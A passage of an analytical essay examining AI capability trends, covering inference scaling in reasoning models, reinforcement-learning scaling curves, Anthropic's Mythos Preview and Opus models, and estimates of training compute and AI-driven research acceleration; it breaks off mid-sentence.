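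These benchmarks favour reasoning models, since two of the three are mathematics tests. But across all the benchmarks for which Epoch had scores from matched pairs of models, it found little or no improvement from reasoning on only about a tenth. One of these was GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken.

Whether the jump breaks the trend in inference compute depends on which part of the compute range one examines. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was probably its starting point. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it the older model fell, which gives the gain at equal inference compute. The rest of the improvement came from writing up to 30 times as many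 tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, contest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI had estimated from the same two models that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. To measure the effect of training alone, it used the reasoning model with extended thinking switched off, which still produced two to three times as many tokens as the older model. Ord's method corrects for these extra tokens.

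Ord concludes that most of the gain came from inference compute. The arithmetic is sound, but it measures the shift at the short end of the axis, where the older model sits. At the long end, o1 should be compared with an older model given as much compute, and the closest published result is GPT-4o with 64 votes. Voting closes 4 of the 65 points between GPT-4o's single attempt and o1's, leaving a gap of 61. The comparison involves different companies' models and different versions of the contest, but that can hardly explain the difference between 4 points and 61.

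**The old and new curves nearly meet at short answers and separate as answers get longer, so the main change was in the slope.** GPT-4o gained 2.3 points from a tenfold increase in compute, and o1 gained 30. Reinforcement learning made longer thinking more useful, and OpenAI then let o1 think for longer. The jump depended on both changes together, so we can't assign a fixed percentage of it to each.

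The change in slope can take very little training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to imitate 1,000 worked solutions written by one of Google's reasoning models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 10^19 FLOP, roughly one two-millionth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The share of 2024 AIME problems the model solved rose from 26.7% to 50%.

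Muennighoff and colleagues then controlled the length of the model's thinking stage. They shortened it by inserting the marker that ends it, and prolonged it by replacing that marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model produced it. Prolonging the stage raised the score to 56.7%, where it levelled off. Forcing the model to continue for too long could lead to repetitive loops.

The contest has only 30 problems, so the rise from 50% to 56.7% is two problems. The seven-problem gain from training is firmer evidence. Training on all 59,000 solutions instead of the selected 1,000 made little further difference, which suggests that the model was mostly learning how to use knowledge it already had. However, this is distillation, so the 26 minutes of training don't include the computation behind Google's model. s1 shows that copying the shift takes little compute, but it is weaker evidence of how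 much compute the discovery took.

### Reinforcement learning has its own curve

The step from GPT-4o to o1 spreads out when the horizontal axis counts only reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring this curve on open models, and fitted

pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is reinforcement-learning compute, R0 is the pass rate before training, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one long run accurately predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

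This formula puts the untrained model on the curve with no jump, since the pass rate approaches R0 as C falls towards zero. Training may really start this smoothly, but the fits don't test that, because most of them leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where the data were less regular. OpenAI's chart doesn't test it either, because GPT-4o had no reinforcement learning of this kind and a logarithmic axis can't show zero.

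If the start is smooth too, OpenAI's researchers could have watched o1 pass through every score between GPT-4o's and its own, while the public saw only GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1. The climb can also be very quick, since R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours would take about two days on 2,000 chips. Scores that rise smoothly with reinforcement-learning compute can therefore look like a sudden jump when plotted by date.

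The step from o1 to o3 looks more like movement along the curve. A chart that OpenAI showed at o3's launch in April 2025 plots AIME accuracy over three orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning for o1 and one more for o3. By Ord's reading, accuracy rises from 26% to 88% over these four orders of magnitude. That is about 16 points for each, close to the slope on the original o1 chart. Ord also found that o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens. Ten times as much reinforcement learning thus cut inference compute by a factor of about three, far less than the factor of 15 that Jones found for ten times the training in Hex.

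Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that these slopes come from a handful of points on charts with missing numbers, and that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was still cheap. Better methods can change the slope substantially. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the curve for their best recipe rises more than twice as steeply as the curve for GRPO, the method used to train R1.

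The ceiling can also move. In one test by Khatri and colleagues, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision raised the predicted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed early gains but raised the ceiling. A larger model beat a smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues warn that some methods that look best in short runs fall behind in long ones.

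The early part of a curve also doesn't show how soon it will flatten. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line against log compute and a curve with a ceiling to their first 200 training steps, and both fitted almost perfectly. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code bent towards a ceiling. OpenAI's straight lines for o1 are therefore weak evidence about how long the method would keep producing gains as compute increased.

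### Did progress speed up after 2024?

A one-off shift would put the reasoning models on a higher line with the same slope. If the new method also made later gains easier, the line should be steeper. The table compares OpenAI's early reasoning models with Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning training. That trend ends in February 2025, so the table extends it for o3.

| Model | ECI | Non-reasoning trend that day | Lead | Years at 6 points a year |
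|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 | 10.7 | 1.8 |

The first reasoning models did not clearly break the trend. In mid-September 2024, the upper end of Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model without reasoning training was 137.8, and o1-mini scored just below that. By mid-December the upper end was 139.2, and o1 scored 3.5 points above it. A forecaster who tracked only general capability by date did not have solid evidence of a break until December, three months after OpenAI published its AIME results.

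Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the trend more formally in April 2026, using four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks

Epoch fitted eight candidate trends to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. A third was a line that could bend once, at whatever point best fitted the data. The other five curved upwards at different rates, the most extreme reaching infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch judged the candidates by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each one to the early models, checked its forecasts for the following six months, then added the next model and repeated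 the process.

On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up. The pair of lines predicted best across them, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. But on each measure, some of the upward curves predicted about as well. The data are stronger evidence against steady progress since 2023 than for a sudden break, because a trend that bent gradually would have produced similar scores.

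WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that the test's format may explain this, because a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Another explanation is that the WeirdML data go back only about a year before the first reasoning models, which leaves little earlier progress for comparison. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so Wildeford's warning about easily checked tasks applies to the acceleration too.

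The timing also leaves room for other causes. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated the date of the break from the data. It found that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, and that the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by 40% in October. With so few record-setting models, these dates could easily be off by several months, but if the April date is right, a method released in September can't have caused the change. Epoch's most recent analysis also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so anything else that changed from then on, such as better training data, also steepens the second of its two lines.

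The faster rate has at least lasted. In June 2026, 21 months after o1-mini, the record ECI score was still within a point of the reasoning line.

### The same score for fewer tokens

None of these trends by date holds inference compute fixed. If each new model simply used more reasoning tokens than the last, much of the 14 points a year would come from moving along the inference curve, and users would pay for the extra compute on every answer. One way to check is to compare how many tokens different models need to reach the same score.

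Ord found that GPT-5 matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on a programming benchmark and on GPQA Diamond, the same saving as from o1 to o3. Epoch AI reports a larger saving on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To solve about 27% of them, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token costs more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

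So the curve has kept shifting since o1, and longer thinking can't explain all of the progress. But these are benchmark results, and Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do better on benchmarks than on other work, so the true saving may be smaller.

Epoch's rate also gives a rough conversion between inference compute and time. The early o3 cost about $4,560 per puzzle at its high setting, roughly 175 times the $26 it cost at its low setting. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, the high-setting score should cost $26 per puzzle two to three years later. By that measure, OpenAI's spending on the December 2024 demonstration produced the result two to three years before most users could have afforded it.

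## Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7: a jump when the compute is not disclosed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced two models nine days apart. It gave the stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It released the other, Claude Opus 4.7, to the general public and conceded that it was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). On the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, Mythos Preview was well above the company's earlier trend and Opus 4.7 was close to it. Anthropic did not disclose the training compute of either model, so outsiders can measure the jump against calendar time but can only guess how it looks against compute.

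### A ratio of two slopes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the AECI as a way of detecting whether the company's progress was speeding up. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic takes each of its own models at its best-scoring setting and keeps only those that set a new company record. It then picks one model as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides one slope by the other:

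slope ratio = later points per year ÷ earlier points per year

A ratio of 2 would mean that the scores had started to rise twice as fast. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, and these two gave the lowest and highest ratios:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes are nearly identical. The later ones differ so much because Mythos Preview is the only new point, and the two fits spread its lead over different lengths of time. Suppose the second line starts on the old one at the breakpoint and runs straight to the new model. Then

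ratio ≈ 1 + d ÷ (s·T)

where d is the new model's height above the old line, s is the old slope, and T is the time in years since the breakpoint. Anthropic later put d at 5.8 points and s at 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.6 came out 61 days before Mythos Preview, which gives a ratio of about 3.6. Opus 4.5 came out 134 days before, which gives about 2.2. The published ratios are further apart because the real fits also have to accommodate the scatter of the other models, but the time since the breakpoint explains most of the range.

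The ratio is also sensitive to the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the model a month later, the shortcut formula would give 2.4 instead of 3.6 for the later breakpoint. So 4.28 is a poor estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. It would reflect a lasting rate of progress only if the next models stayed on the steeper line, and Anthropic said it did not know whether they would.

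Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks are too easy to place the model precisely. When Anthropic refitted the index on random subsets of the benchmarks, the score varied widely. Anthropic found an upward bend, but its size changed significantly with the data and method. The company said it was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could emphasize or hide what Mythos Preview is good at.

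### Five months ahead and one month ahead

In a simpler comparison, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 fits one line to the eight record-setting Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and reports how far above that line each new model scores. Dividing that distance by the line's slope, 13.6 points a year, gives the model's lead over the trend in years.

| Model | Points above the earlier line | Months ahead |
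|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

This measure is steadier than the slope ratio. It doesn't require choosing a breakpoint, and announcing Mythos Preview a month later would have cut the model's lead by exactly one month. Anthropic considers the Opus 4.7 result within the error of the old trend.

The slope here is 13.6, compared with 15.7 in the first system card. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes a mistake that probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it first set the wrong one at 130, which stretched the scale. It corrected this in the Opus 4.7 system card. The stretching multiplied both slopes equally, so it didn't change their ratio.

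Using release dates may understate the lead. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If that version had already been as good as the final one, it would have been 7.4 points above the line on that date, or six and a half months ahead. This is an upper limit, because the model improved after February and Anthropic presumably also used its earlier models internally before releasing them.

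The gap between the two April models holds up on a different set of tests. Anthropic rescored them for its Opus 4.8 system card in May, using 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, a difference of 4.2 points. The earlier figures imply 4.5. Opus 4.8 itself scored 155.5. If the old line is extended to late May, Opus 4.8 is about one point above it, just as Opus 4.7 was in April. **Anthropic's Opus models therefore stayed on the old trend for two releases while Mythos Preview was well above it.**

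### Was it a jump for the whole field?

The public ECI data that Epoch AI used in September 2026 does not include Mythos Preview, but it shows how the rest of the field was doing that spring.

| Record on the public ECI | Score | Trend that day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

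From March to June the record rose by 3.9 points in 96 days, or 15 points a year, close to the long-run rate of 14. GPT-5.5 Pro was the furthest above the trend, by about six weeks of progress.

Mythos Preview's place on this scale is only approximate, because Anthropic warns that its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Opus 4.7 has a public score of 155.9. Adding the gap of 4.2 to 4.5 points between the two models puts Mythos Preview at a little over 160, less than a point above the field's trend for that day. A reader commenting on the essay *My picture of the present in AI* compared Anthropic's chart with the public scores of older Claude models and got 163 or 164. That looks too high, because a score of 164 would make Mythos Preview better than its successor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same model as Fable 5 but without the extra safeguards. Even 164 is just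 inside Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record.

So on general capability, Mythos Preview probably set a record without breaking the field's trend. It could be five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend and still roughly on the field's because Anthropic had been behind. In February, Opus 4.6 was 2 points below the public trend, and OpenAI released a slightly stronger model on the same day. In April, Opus 4.7 was 4 points below. Mythos Preview put Anthropic back in the lead, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached about the same level 16 days later.

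The results differ for skill at attacking software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compares the models with the trend since early 2025. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model turns a known weakness into a working attack. In Anthropic's own test of this skill, on Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of trials, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7 and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A person responsible for software security had good reason to treat April 2026 as a jump, regardless of what the general index showed.

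The evidence on finding weaknesses, as opposed to exploiting them, is harder to interpret because inference compute changed at the same time. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and nobody had given older models a comparable budget for the same search. Some of the increase may therefore come from using more inference compute rather than from a more capable model. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

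### What Anthropic has said and what others infer

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but the hardest for it to support publicly, because the details are commercially and scientifically sensitive. It gave some external reviewers more information.

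The statement addresses whether AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, but not how much compute the company used. A human advance could be a more efficient method, but it could also be a way to train a much larger model without the run failing, in which case most of the gain would be movement along the curve of capability against compute. Anthropic lists compute, along with staff and tools, among the things that affect its pace, and nothing it has published about Mythos Preview rules out compute as an explanation for the jump.

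Outsiders have mostly attributed the jump to model size. Leaked material described Mythos Preview as part of a new tier of models, larger than Opus. The review *Opus 4.7 Part 1* argues that Mythos Preview is above trend because it can use its extra size, and cites as support that Opus 4.7 is still on the old trend line. Anthropic released the two models almost together, so its know-how should have been similar for both. If the jump had come from a post-training improvement that took little compute, Anthropic could probably have applied it to Opus 4.7 too, but Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing relative to trend.

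The same result has other possible explanations. Opus 4.7 may have started from an older pretrained model, in which case it would not have benefited from a better pretraining method developed later. The small-model experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* showed that some methods help only at large scale, so the research and the size may have mattered together. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on the output of Mythos Preview, its place on the line already includes some help from the larger model.

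*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) doubts that either a research breakthrough or larger-scale pretraining was the main cause of the model's skill at cyberattacks, and suspects that Anthropic was the first to use reinforcement learning seriously for this purpose. That would explain the large lead in exploit development. It would also make reinforcement-learning compute on security tasks, which might be a small part of the total, the relevant horizontal axis. The low scores of Opus 4.7 don't count against this idea, since Anthropic had an obvious reason not to give a public model the same training. But the idea explains the 5.8 points on the AECI less convincingly, because they come from a broad set of tests. Mythos Preview also did better on one of Anthropic's research tasks, speeding up the training of a small language model 52-fold on average, compared with 34-fold for Opus 4.6.

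By July the lead over the Opus series had mostly gone. Opus 5 scored 161.6 on the public ECI, less than a point below Fable 5. The review *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 was also close to Mythos 5 on two exploit-writing benchmarks when both models had two hours, but fell behind when they had six. Anthropic could therefore deliver most of the April gain in an Opus model three and a half months later. Anthropic does not disclose model sizes, so this could mean that its methods had improved or that Opus had grown.

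### From megawatts to 10^27 FLOP

Outsiders can estimate undisclosed training compute from the hardware or from the size of the model and its training data. An estimate based on benchmark scores would be circular here, as it was for GPT-4.5.

Another comment on *My picture of the present in AI* uses the hardware. It starts from the guess that a leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing power in late 2025 and devoted 300 megawatts of that to one training run. This is enough for about 200,000 H100 chips, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, and either would perform about 4 × 10^20 operations a second. The figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of an H100 compared with the 16-bit arithmetic behind the estimates for GPT-4.5. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, and the comment assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed:

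4 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

None of these inputs comes from Anthropic. If the run had used half the power and 16-bit arithmetic, the estimate would be a quarter as large. The essay *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives the same figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5 and possibly for GPT-5.5, but the match suggests that both figures come from the same calculation, so the essay adds little independent support.

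The comment also checks whether a model of plausible size could use this much compute. It guesses that Mythos Preview has about 10 trillion parameters in total, because that would suit the Google chips that Anthropic may have designed it for. If about one parameter in eight is active for each token, that is roughly 1.2 trillion active parameters, and training on 120 tokens for each of them gives

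6 × (1.2 × 10^12) × (120 × 1.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP

The two results agree, but the second depends heavily on the share of parameters that are active. Another reader objected that recent open models activate closer to one in twenty. A model with 10 trillion parameters would then have 0.5 trillion active, and at the same ratio of text to parameters, the run would take only 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. That estimate is probably too low, because more sparsely activated models may need more text per active parameter. Still, the plausible range covers most of an order of magnitude.

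A run of 10^27 FLOP would not have been unusual for the industry. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and growth of 4- to 5-fold a year from March 2023 would bring that to between 1.5 × 10^27 and 2.9 × 10^27 by April 2026. A run of 10^27 would put Mythos Preview on this trend or a few months behind it, which fits its estimated position on the public ECI, near the trend for its date.

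The 5.8-point lead is over Anthropic's own trend, so the training run should be compared with Anthropic's earlier ones. A run that was ordinary for the industry could have been a large step up for Anthropic if its previous models were smaller. Older figures give some support for this, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train in 2024. There are no reliable estimates for the recent Claude models.

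### What the missing figure could hide

The Llama families offer a way to estimate how much extra compute would explain the jump. Within them, a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 to 15 points on the public scale. If the AECI behaves similarly, whether Mythos Preview breaks the trend depends on how its compute compares with what a Claude model on Anthropic's usual growth path would have used.

| Compute relative to Anthropic's usual path | Extra points expected | Mythos Preview against compute |
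|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 5.8 points above the curve |
| 3 times as much | 4 to 7 | about on the curve |
| 10 times as much | 9 to 15 | 3 to 9 points below the curve |

Using 2.4 to 4.4 times the usual compute would account for the whole lead, and 2 to 3 times would account for the gap to Opus 4.7. Guesses about model size imply a large enough increase. The commenter who guessed 10 trillion parameters for Mythos Preview put Opus 4 at about 3 trillion, and another reader cites Elon Musk's estimate of about 5 trillion for Opus. By these guesses, Mythos Preview would be two to three times as large as Opus, and if Anthropic increased the training text in proportion, the compute would be 4 to 11 times as high.

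If these guesses are right, Mythos Preview should have done better than it did. But they are based on which chips Anthropic might have used, and a threefold error in the compute would change the expected score by about as much as the lead that needs explaining. All three rows of the table remain possible. The first would mean that the researchers had made a breakthrough in method that cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.4 to 4.4, on top of the usual rate of improvement. The middle row seems the most likely, given the leaked tier and the Opus models that stayed on the old line, but this evidence is indirect.

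Inference compute is also undisclosed. Anthropic scores each model at its best setting, and on the public index Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 3 points from a larger thinking budget alone. Part of the 5.8 points came from longer thinking if Mythos Preview's best setting used many more tokens than Opus 4.6's, but none did if the two used about the same number.

Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing only compute ratios, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Outsiders could tell which row of the table applies if they knew the ratio of Mythos Preview's training compute to Opus 4.6's, given separately for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

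## Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic in 2026: faster research or more compute

Outsiders could not tell how much of Mythos Preview's lead came from extra compute. In the autumn of 2026, two groups with access to company records studied the same problem more broadly. Google examined its own progress for the release of Gemini 4 Argon and found no significant speed-up. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, by then mostly because AI was helping with research.

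When scores start to rise faster by date, the company may be using bigger training runs, more researchers, more compute for experiments, or AI that does part of the research. A chart of scores by date looks the same in every case. Scores rise by b(gC + gE) points a year, where gC and gE are the yearly growth of training compute and of efficiency, in orders of magnitude, and b is the number of points gained per order of magnitude. Bigger training runs raise gC. The other three raise gE, so even a perfect record of training compute can't show which of them is responsible.

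### Google's steady trend

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, though some components are being automated while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article on the report, Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

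Argon scored above the trend, which Google credits to more compute and more organizational investment. When an index rises steadily, a lead in months can be converted into compute. If training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold (close to Epoch AI's older estimate of 2.8-fold), effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, or 1.24-fold a month. Each month of lead then takes about 24% more training compute than the trend would supply. A three-month lead takes 1.9 times the trend's compute, and a six-month lead 3.7 times.

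A large company can find that much extra compute for an important model, so Google's explanation is plausible for a lead of a few months. But a training method that reduced the compute needed by the same factor would have produced the same lead. Comparing Argon's training compute with that of its predecessors would help to distinguish the two explanations.

A single model above the trend line is weak evidence of faster research. If Google raises its spending once and then grows it at the usual rate, Argon and its successors will all be above the old line by the same amount. If AI is making research faster and faster, the gap should widen with each model.

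AI could have contributed to Google's progress even though the trend stayed steady. Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, and a company normally compensates by hiring and by buying more compute. AI assistance could have offset some of the added difficulty, in which case Google's progress would have slowed without it.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind sounded much less cautious. He called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true, because Google had released newer Gemini models since the October report, and AI can be important to a lab's work without making the whole process faster than before. The News International also linked the remark to faster releases, but a company that releases twice as many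 models, each half as big an improvement, progresses at the same rate. The October finding is better evidence about acceleration because Google compared scores with an earlier trend.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better data than an outside analysis could. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working on the project full-time from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

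The staff worked from records and interviews and did not try Anthropic's unreleased models themselves. They did have those models' scores and the date each model became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this date lets METR place an unreleased model on the same timeline as the released ones.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's AECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new trend at about 29 points a year. That implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, so a year of progress at the new rate equals nearly two years at the old one.

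The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Measuring an acceleration means comparing the gaps between models on such an index, and those gaps are less reliable than the models' order.

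The ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible reasons. The index may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The team was not unanimous, and it drew on evidence besides the AECI. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks.

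### A jump, a steeper line, or both

The AECI's rise through April depended on one model, Mythos Preview, which was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend line. METR's steeper line, which rises 14 more points a year, would have been 6 or 7 points above the old line by then. Mythos Preview therefore fits the steeper line, but it would fit a one-off jump just as well. The slope ratio Anthropic published at the time could not distinguish between the two.

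The main new evidence is the unreleased models, which raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. That argument is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included.

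A jump combined with a smaller acceleration remains possible. dprkay refitted the data with a step at Mythos Preview and found that the trend was 1.63 times as steep after it as before. Starting the new line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. Keeping only the Opus models gave a very steep recent trend of 34.8 points a year, perhaps because Anthropic could train them on the output of Mythos models. That pace can't last, since the Opus line would soon cross the Mythos line. With so few models, the answer depends a good deal on which ones are included.

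One unusually large training run can produce a jump in capability, but the trend won't get steeper without a continuing change in the inputs.

### Could training compute have done it?

METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster than before. It bases this on Anthropic's internal records, which, according to METR as quoted by Mowshowitz, included training compute for each domain and metrics for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders cannot repeat this check, but they can calculate how large an increase in compute would have been needed to produce the acceleration.

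Take the same growth rates as for Argon, 4.5-fold a year for training compute and threefold for efficiency. In orders of magnitude these are 0.65 and 0.48, so effective compute grows by 1.13 a year. Progress 1.9 times as fast requires

1.9 × 1.13 = 2.15 orders of magnitude a year

If efficiency still supplies 0.48 orders of magnitude of this, training compute has to supply the other 1.67. **Anthropic would have had to increase its training compute about 47-fold (10^1.67) in a year instead of 4.5-fold.** That is more than two thirds of the 68-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took OpenAI 2.8 years. Anthropic would have to repeat it every year to stay on the steeper line.

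The next table repeats the calculation for other ratios that METR obtained. Its last column shows the opposite case, in which training compute grows at its usual pace and efficiency gains account for all of the acceleration.

| Progress compared with the old rate | Compute growth needed per year, efficiency at its usual pace | Efficiency growth needed per year, compute at its usual pace |
|---|---|---|
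| 1.1 times | 5.8-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 1.4 times | 13-fold | 8.5-fold |
| 1.9 times | 47-fold | 31-fold |
| 2.9 times | about 630-fold | about 420-fold |

At a ratio of 1.1, there would hardly be an acceleration to explain, and a modest increase in spending would be enough to account for it. At 1.9, training compute alone is an implausible cause, even to someone without METR's access to the records. But a 31-fold efficiency improvement in one year is also extraordinary, given that Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the field is sixfold.

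These figures use growth rates for the industry, not for Anthropic. Assuming sixfold efficiency growth instead of threefold raises the required compute growth from 47-fold to 87-fold, because the old trend would then have been faster and nearly doubling its pace would take more compute. The calculation also assumes that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points at every scale. Finally, it assumes that Anthropic did not change how much inference compute its models use on the tests, though longer thinking could account for some of the rise.

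The assumption most favourable to METR's conclusion is that efficiency would have kept its old pace while compute grew much faster. A company with much more compute would presumably also run more experiments and find better methods sooner. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress. In the extreme case where efficiency always grows in proportion to compute, both would have to grow 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, which means 17-fold a year for training compute and 8-fold for efficiency. The rise in compute is much less than 47-fold, but still nearly four times the usual annual growth factor.

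METR's finding also bears on Mythos Preview's 5.8-point lead. If Anthropic's training compute was on its usual path in April, the lead came from better methods. It had seemed more likely that Anthropic used about three times its usual compute, because Opus 4.7 stayed on the old line. To reconcile this with METR's finding, dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the company's compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it, so that better methods merely kept the smaller models on the old line. dprkay also considers a weaker reading of METR's sentence, in which compute did not start growing faster over the whole period but one large run still produced a jump. METR's statement makes it unlikely that compute alone drove the acceleration, but it is weaker evidence about any individual model.

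### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If training compute grew as before, efficiency has to supply all of the extra progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, stresses that it must then speed up by more than the overall rate does, because it is only one of two contributors. When progress becomes m times as fast and compute keeps its pace, efficiency growth has to speed up by a factor of

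m + (m − 1)·gC/gE

For m = 1.9 and the growth rates above, this is 3.1. Cotra uses a full doubling and gets about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to efficiency contributing two thirds to half of the old rate of progress.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Forecasters use a simple formula for this in discussions of AI uplift like *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

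 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed the version that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies to METR's report:

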